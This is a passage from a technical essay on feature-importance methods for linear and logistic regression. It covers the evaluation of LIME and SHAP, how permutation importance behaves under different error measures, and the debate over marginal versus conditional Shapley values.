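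The background data, the rows KernelSHAP uses to fill in hidden inputs, determine μᵢ. Analysts often use a small sample or a summary. The mean of a standardised input is then not exactly zero, and inputs on which the person is close to average can change places in the ranking. This could explain why SHAP scored 0.920 instead of 1 for linear regression.

**Automatic feature selection.** In the SHAP library of that period, KernelSHAP by default dropped inputs with small effects when its sample covered less than a fifth of all possible sets of inputs. With 5,000 copies, this happens for models with 15 or more inputs. It could have lowered the scores on Spambase, which has 58 inputs. It cannot have affected Haberman, whose three inputs allow only six sets besides the empty and the full one.

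The tuning could choose a lasso penalty, which removes inputs by setting their coefficients to zero. These inputs are tied in the reference ranking, but LIME ranks them in random order because of its sampling noise. Rahnama and colleagues acknowledge that many unimportant inputs can lower the correlation in this way.

The study's results suggest that categorical inputs lower the scores. On the six all-numeric datasets, LIME averages 0.84 and SHAP 0.68. On the 14 datasets with at least one categorical input, both average 0.01. LIME's 0.84 is close to its 0.885 for linear regression, so the apparent difference between logistic and linear regression may be due to the kind of data. Rahnama and colleagues also reported that scores fell steadily as the number of categorical inputs grew, but treated this as one influence among several.

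Uncentred columns still don't seem enough to explain an average correlation of 0.01, because the tied columns should lower the correlation without removing it. SHAP scored −0.004 on the Audit dataset, which has 23 numeric inputs and three categorical ones. Such unrelated rankings suggest a fault in the comparison, such as scores matched to the wrong columns, though the published tables aren't enough to confirm this.

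Two other results also look wrong in ways that LIME and SHAP could not cause. The study included local permutation importance, which replaces one value in a row with the values from other rows and averages the change in the output. For a linear function, that average is βᵢ(μᵢ − xᵢ), the Shapley value with its sign reversed. With the same background data, local permutation importance and SHAP must therefore have the same absolute scores and get the same marks. On four linear regression datasets, local permutation importance got marks above 0.99, as the algebra predicts for standardised inputs. But on a dataset of earthquakes it got −0.105, while SHAP got 0.845. Rahnama and colleagues concluded from its average mark of 0.677 that additive methods have an advantage in explaining linear regression, but for a linear model its scores are as additive as SHAP's, apart from the sign.

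The cosine similarities, which are 1 when two sets of scores are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated, are even stranger. For linear regression, SHAP's average was 0.075, although its rank correlation was 0.92. Local permutation importance averaged −0.342, which is impossible with absolute values, so this calculation must have kept the signs. But signed Shapley values for standardised inputs should have been almost identical to the reference, with a cosine near 1. The paper also gives two Spearman averages for LIME on linear regression, 0.885 in one table and 0.904 in another.

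### Scaling changes the reference

Rahnama and colleagues repeated the logistic regression experiment with two other ways of scaling the inputs. Min-max scaling maps each input to the range from 0 to 1, and robust scaling subtracts the median and divides by the distance between the quartiles. The average correlations were:

| Scaling | LIME | SHAP | Local permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|
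| Standardised | 0.258 | 0.212 | 0.237 |
| Min-max | 0.165 | 0.239 | 0.067 |
| Robust | 0.192 | 0.298 | 0.176 |

The models' predictive accuracy changed by no more than 0.03 on any dataset. They interpret this as an effect of preprocessing on the accuracy of the explanations. But scaling also changes the reference scores. After min-max scaling, zero represents the lowest value in the data, so βᵢxᵢ measures the contribution relative to the youngest patient instead of the average one. If the youngest patient is 18, the reference score for a 57-year-old's age goes from 0.48 to 0.04 × 39 = 1.56. Marginal Shapley values do not depend on the scaling unless the penalty changes the fit. Part of the variation in the table must therefore come from the reference scores.

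These averages also don't show that one method is better than another. The spread across datasets was about 0.4 for each method, and the study's significance test found no significant difference between the three methods for logistic regression (p = 0.83).

An earlier preprint from the same group, *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021), used the same reference on 20 datasets and reported higher scores. According to the preprint, at least one method usually averaged above 0.4 on a dataset. In the later paper, that is true of only seven of the 20 logistic regressions. Local permutation importance ranked first on Spearman's correlation in the preprint, but LIME ranked first in the later paper. Because the results changed this much between versions, this sanity check is weak evidence about the methods it tests.

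### What the design leaves open

In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer tested the same idea more broadly. They derived the correct scores from the structure of additive models and compared them with the scores from LIME, SHAP and three other methods on thousands of synthetic tasks and several real ones. Every method eventually gave wrong scores, especially when the model contained interactions. Interactions do little to explain the results for logistic regression, since its log-odds contain none unless the analyst adds them.

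The 2023 study cannot separate the effect of model type from that of data type, because it fitted only one of the two regressions to each dataset. Fitting a linear regression to the yes-or-no outcomes of the same 20 classification datasets would have shown whether logistic regression caused the low scores. Rahnama and colleagues also left out the SHAP library's exact explainer for linear models, saying they were testing methods that make no assumptions about the model. Evaluating its attributions against the same reference would have shown how much of the gap came from the baseline, and comparing them with KernelSHAP's would have isolated the estimation error. The code is public, so both checks are still possible.

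## Permutation importance in a linear model

Permutation importance measures how much worse a fitted model's predictions become when an analyst shuffles the values of one input. This calculation needs the outcomes, whereas the analyst can get coefficients and Shapley values from the fitted model without them. The ranking can therefore depend on the error measure and on which rows the analyst uses. In linear regression with squared error, permutation importance ranks the inputs in exactly the same order as the absolute values of the standardised coefficients.

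### Squared error and the squared coefficient

Permutation importance is the average rise in error over several random shuffles of one input's column, with the fitted model unchanged. Fisher and colleagues remove the randomness by pairing each row's value of that input with the other inputs from every other row, which makes 249,500 combinations for 500 patients. For linear models with squared error, they also give a shortcut whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of rows.

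The effect on squared error takes a few lines to derive. Let e be a row's residual, the outcome minus the prediction. Replacing the value x by x′ moves the prediction by β(x′ − x), so the squared error becomes

(e − β(x′ − x))² = e² − 2eβ(x′ − x) + β²(x′ − x)²

The first term is the original error. The middle term averages to zero over all shuffles, because the residuals of a least-squares fit average zero and have no correlation with any input in the training data. In the last term, the average squared difference between two randomly drawn values is twice the variance. Therefore

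rise in error = 2β² × variance of x = 2 × (standardised coefficient)²

Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, proved this for the true regression function when all the variables are normal, and Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, proved it for any least-squares fit. Squaring and doubling keep the inputs in the same order but increase the ratios between them, so an input with twice the standardised coefficient of another gets four times the score.

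The formula has no term for correlation between inputs, but correlation can still affect the score through the coefficient. Gregorutti and colleagues consider two inputs with variance 1 that each have a correlation of τ with the outcome and c with each other. Each coefficient is τ/(1 + c). If τ is 0.5, raising c from 0 to 0.9 lowers both coefficients from 0.50 to 0.26 and both scores from 0.50 to 0.14. An independent third input with a correlation of 0.4 with the outcome has a coefficient of 0.40 and a score of 0.32, so by both measures it ranks below the other two when c is 0 and above them when c is 0.9.

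Penalised models need an extra term. Fisher and colleagues give a formula for any linear model, fitted or not, which amounts to

rise in error = 2β² × variance of x + 2β × covariance of x and the residual

A ridge penalty leaves some covariance between each input and the residuals, equal to λβ/n on the training data, so permuting an input raises the mean squared error by 2β²(variance + λ/n). If the analyst standardised the inputs before the fit, permutation importance still ranks them by the absolute size of their coefficients. Otherwise, the λ/n term raises the scores of low-variance inputs proportionally more. With 500 rows and λ = 10, it doubles the score of a yes-or-no input that is "yes" in 2% of rows and adds about 10% to the score of one that is "yes" in 30%.

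### Logistic regression with log-loss

The usual error measure for a predicted probability is the log-loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If η is the log-odds and y is 1 for yes and 0 for no, the log-loss for one case is log(1 + exp(η)) − yη. Shuffling an input changes η to η′ = η + β(x′ − x), and averaging over rows and shuffles gives

rise in log-loss = β × covariance of x and y + [mean of log(1 + exp(η′)) − mean of log(1 + exp(η))]

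The first term measures how far people with the outcome differ from the whole population on this input. In the four-input example, with the same constant as for the average marginal effects, about 7.9% of the population are ill. Of the ill, 46% smoke, compared with 30% of the whole population. The covariance is 0.079 × (0.46 − 0.30) = 0.013, and multiplying by the coefficient of 0.8 gives 0.010.

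The second term does not involve the outcome. Shuffling leaves the average log-odds unchanged but can change their spread. The function log(1 + exp(η)) is convex, so its mean rises when the spread increases and falls when it decreases. If the inputs are independent, shuffled rows have the same distribution of log-odds as real ones, and the term is zero.

Correlation therefore enters the log-loss score directly. In a model with a constant of zero, two independent standard normal inputs with coefficients of 1 each score 0.18. If their correlation is 0.95, the first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.16, because shuffling one input breaks up rows in which both were high or both low. The score falls to 0.14 although the standardised coefficients have not changed. If the coefficients are 1 and −1 with the same correlation, the inputs' contributions almost cancel in real rows but not in shuffled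 ones, so the first term is 0.01 and the second is 0.20.

On the training data of an unpenalised fit, the average rise cannot be negative. The slope of log(1 + exp(η)) is the predicted probability p, and a curve that bends upwards never falls below its tangent:

log(1 + exp(η′)) ≥ log(1 + exp(η)) + p(η′ − η)

Each case's log-loss therefore rises by at least (p − y)β(x′ − x). In a logistic regression fitted with a constant and no penalty, the residuals y − p average zero and are uncorrelated with every input, so this lower bound averages zero over all cases and shuffles. A single shuffle can still lower the log-loss by chance.

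When the inputs are independent and none moves the log-odds very far, log-loss importance ranks them by the size of their standardised coefficients. The rise in log-loss is the average gap between the curve and its tangent. For small changes, the gap is about half of p(1 − p)β²(x′ − x)², which averages to roughly β² times the variance of x, times the mean of p(1 − p). That mean is the same for every input, so it doesn't affect the order.

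### How the error measure changes the order

The rare condition moves the log-odds by 2, which is too large a change for that approximation to be accurate. The table compares the standardised coefficients with permutation importance under three error measures, with ranks in brackets. AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen ill person has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen healthy one.

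| Input | Standardised coefficient | Rise in log-loss | Fall in AUC | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.48 (1) | 0.0159 (1) | 0.08 (1) | below 0.1 |
| Smoking | 0.37 (2) | 0.0103 (3) | 0.05 (2) | below 0.1 |
| Rare condition | 0.28 (3) | 0.0106 (2) | 0.03 (3) | 0.2 (1) |
| Blood marker | 0.24 (4) | 0.0040 (4) | 0.02 (4) | below 0.1 |

When the inputs are independent and each is either normal or binary, permuting an input raises log-loss by its standardised coefficient times its average marginal effect per standard deviation. The condition has the largest average marginal effect per standard deviation, 3.8 percentage points, which moves it just ahead of smoking in permutation importance.

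AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. A patient with the condition already ranks above nearly everyone else, so the size of the jump hardly matters, and only 2% of patients have the condition. AUC can also give several inputs the same importance. If a model separates ill from healthy people perfectly and by a wide margin, shuffling a weak input may leave every ill person ranked above every healthy one, and the input's importance is then zero whatever its coefficient.

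Accuracy changes only when a prediction crosses the cut-off. With a cut-off of one half, the example model predicts illness for about 0.3% of the population, nearly all of them people with the rare condition. Its accuracy is 92%, practically the same as if it predicted that everyone was healthy. Shuffling age, smoking or the marker rarely changes anyone's predicted class, and in a test set of 1,000 people each changed classification moves accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, so these three of the four inputs would often tie in importance.

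Researchers noticed the problem in random forests, which average many decision trees. Janitza, Strobl and Boulesteix (2013), in *An AUC-based permutation variable importance measure for random forests*, proposed switching to AUC when one outcome is much rarer than the other. *Compensation of feature selection biases accompanied with improved predictive performance* explains that scores based on the error rate put more weight on the majority class, while AUC favours neither. For logistic regression, log-loss has the further advantage that fitting the model minimises it.

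*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) attributes disagreement between explanations to interactions and dependence between inputs. The example has neither, yet its rankings differ. Its definition of disagreement compares only explanations that measure the same aspect of a model's behaviour, so *GRANITE* excludes disagreements that come from the choice of error measure.

### Training data and test data

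*Interprétabilité des modèles* (2020), a French study of interpretability methods in insurance, distinguishes two uses of permutation importance. It shows how much the model relies on an input when computed on training data, and how much the input contributes to performance on unseen cases when computed on test data.

In a linear regression with independent inputs, suppose an input's true coefficient is b and its fitted coefficient is β. Its permutation importance is 2β² times its variance on the training data, but about 2βb times its variance on a large test set. An irrelevant input almost always gets a fitted coefficient slightly different from zero, so its score is positive on the training data and about zero on the test set. If β and b have opposite signs, the test score is negative, meaning the model predicts better with scrambled values than with real ones. Fisher and colleagues describe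 this case and note that a better model usually exists.

The reassuring result for test data does not hold when inputs are correlated. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) derives the score of an irrelevant input that is correlated with relevant ones and finds that it does not shrink to zero as the test set grows. Suppose a relevant and an irrelevant input, both with variance 1, have a correlation of ρ. If the irrelevant input gets a coefficient of δ by chance, the other coefficient shifts by about −ρδ to compensate. Shuffling the irrelevant input removes this compensation, and the test error rises by about 2ρ²δ². At a correlation of 0.95, that is 90% of the score on the training data. Treating such scores as evidence of a link to the outcome would therefore produce false positives.

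### Conditional shuffling and refitting without the input

Two other methods measure only what an input adds to the others. Conditional shuffling replaces a value with one that is plausible given the rest of the row. In an example from Fisher and colleagues, a model predicts promotion from age and wealth. Swapping wealth only between people of the same age shows how much the model relies on information in wealth that age doesn't provide. Drop-and-refit, which statisticians call leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), removes the input, fits a new model to the remaining ones and compares the two models' errors.

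In linear regression, the scores from conditional shuffling and from refitting both depend on u, the share of an input x's variance that the other inputs do not explain. If the inputs are jointly normal, x is a weighted sum of the other inputs plus an independent remainder with variance u × variance of x. Conditional shuffling replaces only the remainder, so the error rises by 2β²u × variance of x. After a refit, the other coefficients adjust to make up for the predictable part of x, and the model loses only the remainder, so the error rises by β²u × variance of x. Hooker and Mentch prove that the scores from refitting have these values up to a small error whenever the inputs depend on each other linearly, even if they are not normal.

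The table applies the formulas to three inputs with variance 1. A and B have a correlation of 0.95, so u is 1 − 0.95², or about 10%, for each of them. C is independent of both.

| Input | Coefficient | Shuffling | Conditional shuffling | Drop-and-refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

C moves from last place to first. Dropping A and B together would raise the error by 0.98, forty times as much as dropping either alone, so their low scores do not mean that both can be dropped. Hooker and Mentch therefore recommend removing or shuffling pairs of inputs together. If all inputs are independent, u is 1 and the three methods agree on the order.

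Drop-and-refit therefore ranks inputs by their significance tests rather than their coefficients. In a least-squares fit, the t-statistic is the coefficient divided by its standard error, and removing the input raises the mean squared error on the training data by exactly t² × s²/n, where s² is the estimated error variance. Since s² and n are the same for every input, the scores rank the inputs by the absolute value of t. In logistic regression, the rise in training log-loss after refitting without the input, multiplied by 2n, is exactly the likelihood-ratio statistic that standard software reports.

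Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025), in *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, derive the same contrast for validation data when all inputs are equally correlated. In their formulas, scores from shuffling an input follow the coefficients, and scores from refitting without it follow the t-statistics. The derivation of the second result is partly circular, because they assumed the match with the t-statistic to find the formula for how the remaining coefficients change when an input is removed. They then checked this formula against simulations with 3 to 12 inputs and 20 to 2,000 rows. The identity for training data does not need that assumption.

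They use "predictive sensitivity" for what shuffling measures and "model necessity" for what refitting measures, and they don't argue for either. Fisher and colleagues object to treating model necessity as a property of a model. Its score comes from two fitted models, so it does not show how much either relies on the input. Someone who wants to know how a bank's existing model uses income should shuffle income, while a hospital deciding whether to stop paying for a blood test should refit the model without it.

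### Rows that could not exist

Shuffling one of two dependent inputs creates rows that never occur. Hooker and Mentch (joined by Zhou in the later journal version) give the example of a model that includes sex and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. A score based on such rows depends on how the model extrapolates beyond its training data.

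They tested the consequences on data simulated from a linear formula with ten inputs. Five inputs had a coefficient of 1, one had 0, and the others had 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. All ten had the same distribution. They trained random forests, neural networks and linear regressions on 2,000 rows and repeated this 50 times. When the inputs were independent, all three kinds of model ranked them correctly. When two of the inputs with a coefficient of 1 had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked those two above the other three with that coefficient, and often above the input with a coefficient of 1.2. The linear regressions kept the correct order.

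A second simulation, in which the outcome depended only on the first of two correlated inputs, shows why. Where there were data, the random forest's predictions also depended only on the first input. But in the empty corners, where one input is high and the other low, they varied with the irrelevant input too. Shuffling sends many rows into those corners. A linear regression applies the same slope there as everywhere else. Hooker and Mentch attribute the problem to the combination of flexible models and correlated inputs, and say that neither is enough to cause it alone.

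Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) repeated the ten-input experiment in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, but treated the conditional shuffling scores as correct. They therefore expect the two correlated inputs to score 0.033 each instead of 0.167, and count the linear regression's ordinary shuffling scores as wrong because they stay close to 0.167. But the formula 2β² × variance gives 0.167 for a coefficient of 1, so the ordinary shuffling scores are correct for this regression, and conditional shuffling measures something different.

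Their other example is more damaging because it involves a linear regression that contains products of inputs. They fitted it to the Boston Housing data, which covers 506 districts with an average home value of about $22,500. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large lots raised the squared error by about 220, although the variance of the home values is only 84. Conditional shuffling raised the error by 0.72. Marginal SHAP values had the same problem as ordinary shuffling. For one district with a predicted value of 6.0, in thousands of dollars, the property tax rate had a SHAP value of 448, and some of the artificial rows used to compute it had predictions near −1,000. Both methods can combine high values of two inputs that are never both high in real data, and the product of those values can be enormous.

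Permuting an input can create unrealistic rows. A logistic regression without product terms is safe from this problem in one respect, because its log-odds formula is the same everywhere. With product terms, its probabilities stay between 0 and 1, but its log-loss has no upper limit, so a few unrealistic rows can dominate the score.

Conditional shuffling avoids such rows only if the analyst can model how the inputs depend on each other. A common method is to predict the input from the others, shuffle the prediction errors across rows and add them back to the predictions. This can still produce values outside the input's possible range. Borgonovo and colleagues first convert each input to a normal scale and convert it back afterwards, which keeps every value within the observed range. The new rows follow the original distribution if the converted inputs are jointly normal. The R package *xplainfi*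 also offers a method based on decision trees that handles mixtures of numeric and categorical inputs.

### Testing whether a score differs from zero

Standard errors for permutation importance are hardest to obtain for irrelevant inputs. In linear regression, an input's importance is proportional to β². If the true coefficient is zero, the importance measured on the training data is proportional to the squared estimation error in the coefficient, which is never negative and does not follow a normal distribution. The usual confidence interval therefore fails for the irrelevant inputs that a test is meant to detect.

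Föge, Schmid and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Central Limit Theorem for the Permutation Importance Measure* that a random forest's permutation importance scores approach a normal distribution as the amount of data grows. Their proof assumes independent inputs, additive effects, and an input whose true importance is above zero. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) notes that both conditional shuffling and drop-and-refit need a corrected variance when the true importance is zero. It also notes that drop-and-refit gives too many false positives when inputs are highly correlated.

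*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) finds that when an input is shuffled without refitting the model, much of the error from imperfect training cancels. This happens because the same model makes the predictions before and after the shuffle, and the importance score subtracts one loss from the other. With ordinary shuffling, the error cancels only if the shuffled rows stay within the range of input combinations that the data cover. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) proposes a test of whether an input adds anything beyond the other inputs, with guarantees that do not require a large sample.

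For an unpenalised logistic regression, the likelihood-ratio test addresses that question without any shuffling. The test relies on a large-sample approximation, though, and the hospital with only ten patients who have the rare condition may have too little data for it. Lasso and ridge fits have no equally simple test, so the newer methods are more useful there.

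## Correlated inputs and the two kinds of Shapley value

The marginal and conditional versions of the Shapley value give the same scores when inputs are independent, as they are in the four-input example. Inputs in real data are usually correlated, and then the two versions can rank the inputs of the same logistic regression differently.

Suppose the blood marker in the example rises with age, with a correlation of 0.6, and the coefficients stay the same. A 57-year-old is one standard deviation above the average age. While this patient's marker level is hidden, the marginal version fills it in with levels from the whole population. The conditional version fills it in with the levels of other 57-year-olds, which are on average 0.6 standard deviations higher. In symbols, the output when a set S of inputs is known is

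marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_H)]

conditional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_H) | X_S = x_S]

Here f is the log-odds, x_S the patient's known values, X_H the hidden inputs and E an average over the population. The marginal version ignores the link between known and hidden inputs but keeps the correlations among the hidden inputs.

For a linear model, the marginal score is still β(x − μ), because the hidden inputs enter only through their means, which correlation doesn't change. The marginal scores therefore follow the coefficients even if two inputs have a correlation of 0.99. Correlation can affect the ranking only by changing the fitted coefficients.

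### The conditional score for two inputs

Take two standard normal inputs with correlation r and a model whose log-odds are b₁x₁ + b₂x₂. Among people with a given value of x₁, the average of x₂ is rx₁, and the reverse holds too. The conditional version therefore gives these outputs:

| Known inputs | Average log-odds |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Input 1 | b₁x₁ + rb₂x₁ |
| Input 2 | b₂x₂ + rb₁x₂ |
| Both | b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ |

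Revealing input 1 before input 2 adds b₁x₁ + rb₂x₁. Revealing it afterwards adds b₁x₁ − rb₁x₂, because x₂ had already given away part of x₁. The average of the two orders is

φ₁ = b₁x₁ + (r/2)(b₂x₁ − b₁x₂)

and φ₂ is the same with the subscripts exchanged. The marginal score is only b₁x₁. The additional term gives input 1 half of what it reveals about input 2 and takes away half of what input 2 reveals about it.

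Let the coefficients be 2 and 0, the correlation 0.8, and both inputs 1. The conditional scores are

φ₁ = 2 + 0.4 × (0 − 2) = 1.2

φ₂ = 0 + 0.4 × (2 − 0) = 0.8

The model never uses input 2, yet input 2 gets 40% of the credit. The marginal scores are 2 and 0.

Signs can change as well. If input 1 is 0.5 and input 2 is 2, the conditional scores are −0.6 and 1.6. Input 1 has a positive coefficient and an above-average value, but its score is negative because people whose input 2 is 2 average 1.6 on input 1. In the medical example, a 57-year-old with an average marker level has conditional scores of 0.55 for age and −0.07 for the marker, since an average level is low for that age. The marginal scores are 0.48 and 0.

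With only two such inputs, the conditional version narrows the gap in a global ranking but never reverses the order. By the formula, the mean square of φ₁ exceeds that of φ₂ by (b₁² − b₂²)(1 − r²), so the input with the larger coefficient stays ahead until the correlation reaches 1. Adding a third input can change the order. In the next table, A and B are the two inputs just described, and C is an independent standard normal input with a coefficient of 0.7. Ranks are in brackets.

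| Input | Coefficient | Mean absolute marginal value | Mean absolute conditional value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.60 (1) | 1.15 (1) |
| B | 0 | 0 (3) | 0.64 (2) |
| C | 0.7 | 0.56 (2) | 0.56 (3) |

The conditional version ranks an input that the model ignores above one that it uses.

*Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (2023) shows that, for more than two jointly normal inputs, the conditional score is still a weighted sum of the distances from the means, but every score depends on all the coefficients. Each weight combines the model's coefficients with numbers that come from the inputs' variances and correlations. Chen and colleagues point out that the work of computing those numbers doubles with each added input, but an analyst does it only once and can then explain any number of cases with little computation. Inputs that are far from normal need a model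 of their joint distribution. The package *shapr* (2025) offers several for R and Python, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) estimates the conditional averages with large pretrained models for tables. The conditional score therefore depends on a second model, which may be wrong, in addition to the one it explains.

### Four tests of the two versions

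Chen and colleagues compared the two versions for linear models on simulated and real data. They simulated three standard normal inputs with coefficients of 1, 2 and 3, and used a case in which every input equals 1. If the inputs are independent, both versions return the coefficients. If inputs 2 and 3 have a correlation of r, the two-input formula gives them conditional scores of 2 + r/2 and 3 − r/2. Both scores approach 2.5 as r approaches 1, while input 1 keeps its score of 1. Chen and colleagues also found that estimates from sampled orders converge more slowly as the correlation rises.

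In their second test, Chen and colleagues used survey records of 25,535 Americans to predict death within five years. Their linear model had four inputs: age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. They deliberately left out body mass index (BMI), then computed scores for all five variables. The marginal version gave BMI zero. The conditional version gave it a visible share, and the other inputs scored lower than when the same model was explained with only four variables. They suggest using the conditional version to detect bias, because a model that excludes a sensitive trait may still depend on it through correlated inputs. They concede that a simple correlation analysis could also find such proxies.

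The LendingClub test of advice to borrowers favoured the marginal version, as it was bound to do for a linear model.

The last test is more informative because the right answer didn't depend on either Shapley formula. Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, chose 40 genes at random, and defined an artificial drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They fitted a lasso and ranked the genes by mean absolute Shapley value. Down to any position, the conditional ranking included more of the 40 genes than the marginal one, and both did better than a random order. A lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, and the marginal version gives the dropped genes a value of zero. The conditional version restores some of their credit, but it also credits genes that merely correlate with one of the 40, so its advantage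 could shrink in data where most correlated genes are irrelevant.

They also ranked the genes by the marginal values of an elastic net, a regression whose penalty shares weight among correlated inputs. This ranking found more of the 40 genes than the lasso's marginal values did, and worked about as well as the lasso's conditional values. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. Someone studying the data through a logistic regression may therefore find it easier to change the penalty and read the standardised coefficients.

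### The case against crediting unused inputs

The dispute began with an inconsistency in the original SHAP paper. Lundberg and Lee defined the values with conditional averages but assumed independent inputs to make them computable, so their software returned marginal values. Critics have disagreed about whether to correct the definition or the computation.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the marginal average that the software uses and reject the conditional average in the definition. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the model. Gaining weight may raise a person's blood pressure, but typing a higher weight into a form doesn't change the blood pressure field. Only the entered numbers cause the output, so the effect of fixing some of them while the others vary as they naturally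 do is exactly the marginal average. The marginal version is therefore also called interventional.

Their simplest example has two inputs that are always equal, both 1 half the time and both 0 otherwise, and a model that returns the first input. When both are 1, the conditional version gives each input a score of 0.25, even though changing the second input would never change the output. A nonzero conditional score therefore does not show that the model uses an input.

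Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, turn the same complaint into a formal requirement, which they call Dummy, that an input the model does not refer to must score zero. Shapley's original theorem includes a similar rule, but it applies to the function v, which assigns an output to each set of known inputs, and not to the model f. The conditional version satisfies Shapley's rule but can still violate Dummy. When Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a lasso to records of 442 diabetes patients, seven of the ten inputs got a coefficient of zero, but all seven had nonzero conditional scores. An auditor checking whether a lender's model uses a forbidden input could wrongly conclude from such scores that it does.

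They also show that a conditional score can move in the opposite direction to the output. Suppose the model is 100x + y and the data consist of three equally common rows, with (x, y) equal to (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The conditional score of y is about 16.1 for the row (1, 0), but about −7.9 for the row (1, 1), where both y and the output are higher. This happens because a low y is a sign of a high x in these data, and x affects the output far more than y does.

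They also criticize how conditional averages are estimated. The most direct way is to average the predictions over the training rows that match the known values. If each of a patient's values is unique in the data, only the patient's own row matches, so whichever input is revealed first gets all the credit. Averaged over all the orders, every input then gets the same score, whatever its coefficient. Counting near matches avoids this, but the scores then depend on how near a match must be. This is a serious problem for that estimator, but it doesn't affect the two-input formula, which assumes a normal distribution instead of searching for matching rows.

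### The case against impossible data points

In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) instead keep the conditional definition and correct the software. Marginal values, like shuffled columns in permutation importance, can rely on combinations of inputs that never occur. The paper replaces KernelSHAP's independence assumption with several estimates of the conditional distribution and tests them on simulated data. With a linear model and three equally correlated inputs, the original KernelSHAP was less accurate than all of the new methods once the correlation exceeded 0.05.

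But they measured accuracy as distance from the exact conditional values. Janzing and colleagues also ran simulations with linear models, and they measured error as distance from β(x − μ), the marginal value. Each group's preferred version came out more accurate because the group had used it as the correct answer, so neither set of simulations helps settle the dispute.

Aas and colleagues also applied both versions to a tree-based model of mortgage default with 28 inputs taken from customers' bank accounts. The two versions agreed closely for inputs that were almost independent of the rest. But for one customer, the same group of related inputs raised the predicted risk more than any other group under the conditional version and lowered it more than any other under the marginal version. Aas and colleagues suggest adding up the scores within groups of correlated inputs. In a linear model,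 both versions give each group the same total if each group is independent of the others. In the two-input example, 1.2 + 0.8 and 2 + 0 both equal 2.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue that training does not constrain a model's predictions for impossible rows. They simulated an outlier detector with 20 inputs in which five inputs made each outlier unusual. The marginal version failed to rank those five highest in a quarter of cases with little noise, and in two-thirds of cases with more. The conditional version made far fewer mistakes. This objection largely does not apply to a logistic regression without product terms on the log-odds scale, because the model's average output over any set of rows, possible or not, equals its output at the average inputs. On the probability scale, impossible rows do affect the scores.

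Frye and colleagues' objection about hidden dependence applies fully to linear models. They trained a neural network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then adjusted it with a penalty for depending on sex. The adjusted network made the same predictions for 98.5% of people, but its marginal score for sex fell to zero. The conditional scores were similar for both networks. The same can happen in a linear model. If x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, the models 2x₁ and x₁ + x₂ make identical predictions for every real person. When both inputs equal 1, the marginal scores are 2 and 0 for the first model and 1 and 1 for the second, while the conditional scores are 1 and 1 for both. A lender could therefore bring the coefficient and the marginal score for sex close to zero by moving the weight to inputs that predict sex, with little effect on who gets a loan.

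Frye and colleagues also explain that if a model's predicted probabilities are the true ones, its average prediction given some known inputs is the true probability given those inputs, so an input's conditional value reflects how well that input predicts the outcome. They checked this on a random forest that predicted LSD use from ten yes-or-no inputs about other drugs. They trained another 1,024 forests, one for each subset of the inputs, and computed Shapley values from the accuracy of those forests. These agreed with the original forest's conditional values, so conditional values can approximate what an analyst would learn by refitting the model on every subset.

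### Whether the approach itself is at fault

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice between the versions a catch-22. They accept the objection to impossible data points and add a new objection to the conditional version, which is that its scores depend on which variables the analyst chooses to list. In the two-input example, with coefficients of 2 and 0, a correlation of 0.8 and both values at 1, input 1 gets 1.2 of the 2 points. If the analyst also lists an exact copy of input 2, again with a coefficient of zero, input 1 comes first in only a third of the orders, where it adds 2. In the other two-thirds it adds 0.4, because input 2 or its copy already accounts for the other 1.6. Input 1's score falls to 0.93, less than half the total, even though it is the only input the model uses.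 The two unused variables share the remaining 1.07. The marginal scores stay at 2, 0 and 0.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are ill-suited as a general measure of importance. They object to the additivity rule in Shapley's theorem because it gives odd results for models that multiply inputs together. That objection has little force for logistic regression without product terms, because its log-odds are already additive. They also acknowledge that for a linear model with independent inputs, the Shapley value matches the common intuition about suitably scaled coefficients. Their concern about users applies to any model, however. They cite a survey in which many data scientists misunderstood what the SHAP software computes and still relied on it to judge whether a model was ready for use.

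Chen and colleagues replied that having two versions isn't a flaw, because each is useful for a different purpose. Marginal values are "true to the model" and suit a rejected loan applicant, while conditional values are "true to the data" and suit a biologist looking for genes. Their own elastic net result weakens their advice about conditional values, since it shows that a better choice of model can serve the same purpose. They also hope to avoid the choice by rewriting models in terms of independent underlying factors, for which the two versions agree.

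Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, dispute the labels, on the grounds that conditional values depend on the model as much as on the data. They propose reporting both kinds of information by splitting each conditional value into a direct part and a part that arises through dependent inputs. For two inputs, the split is

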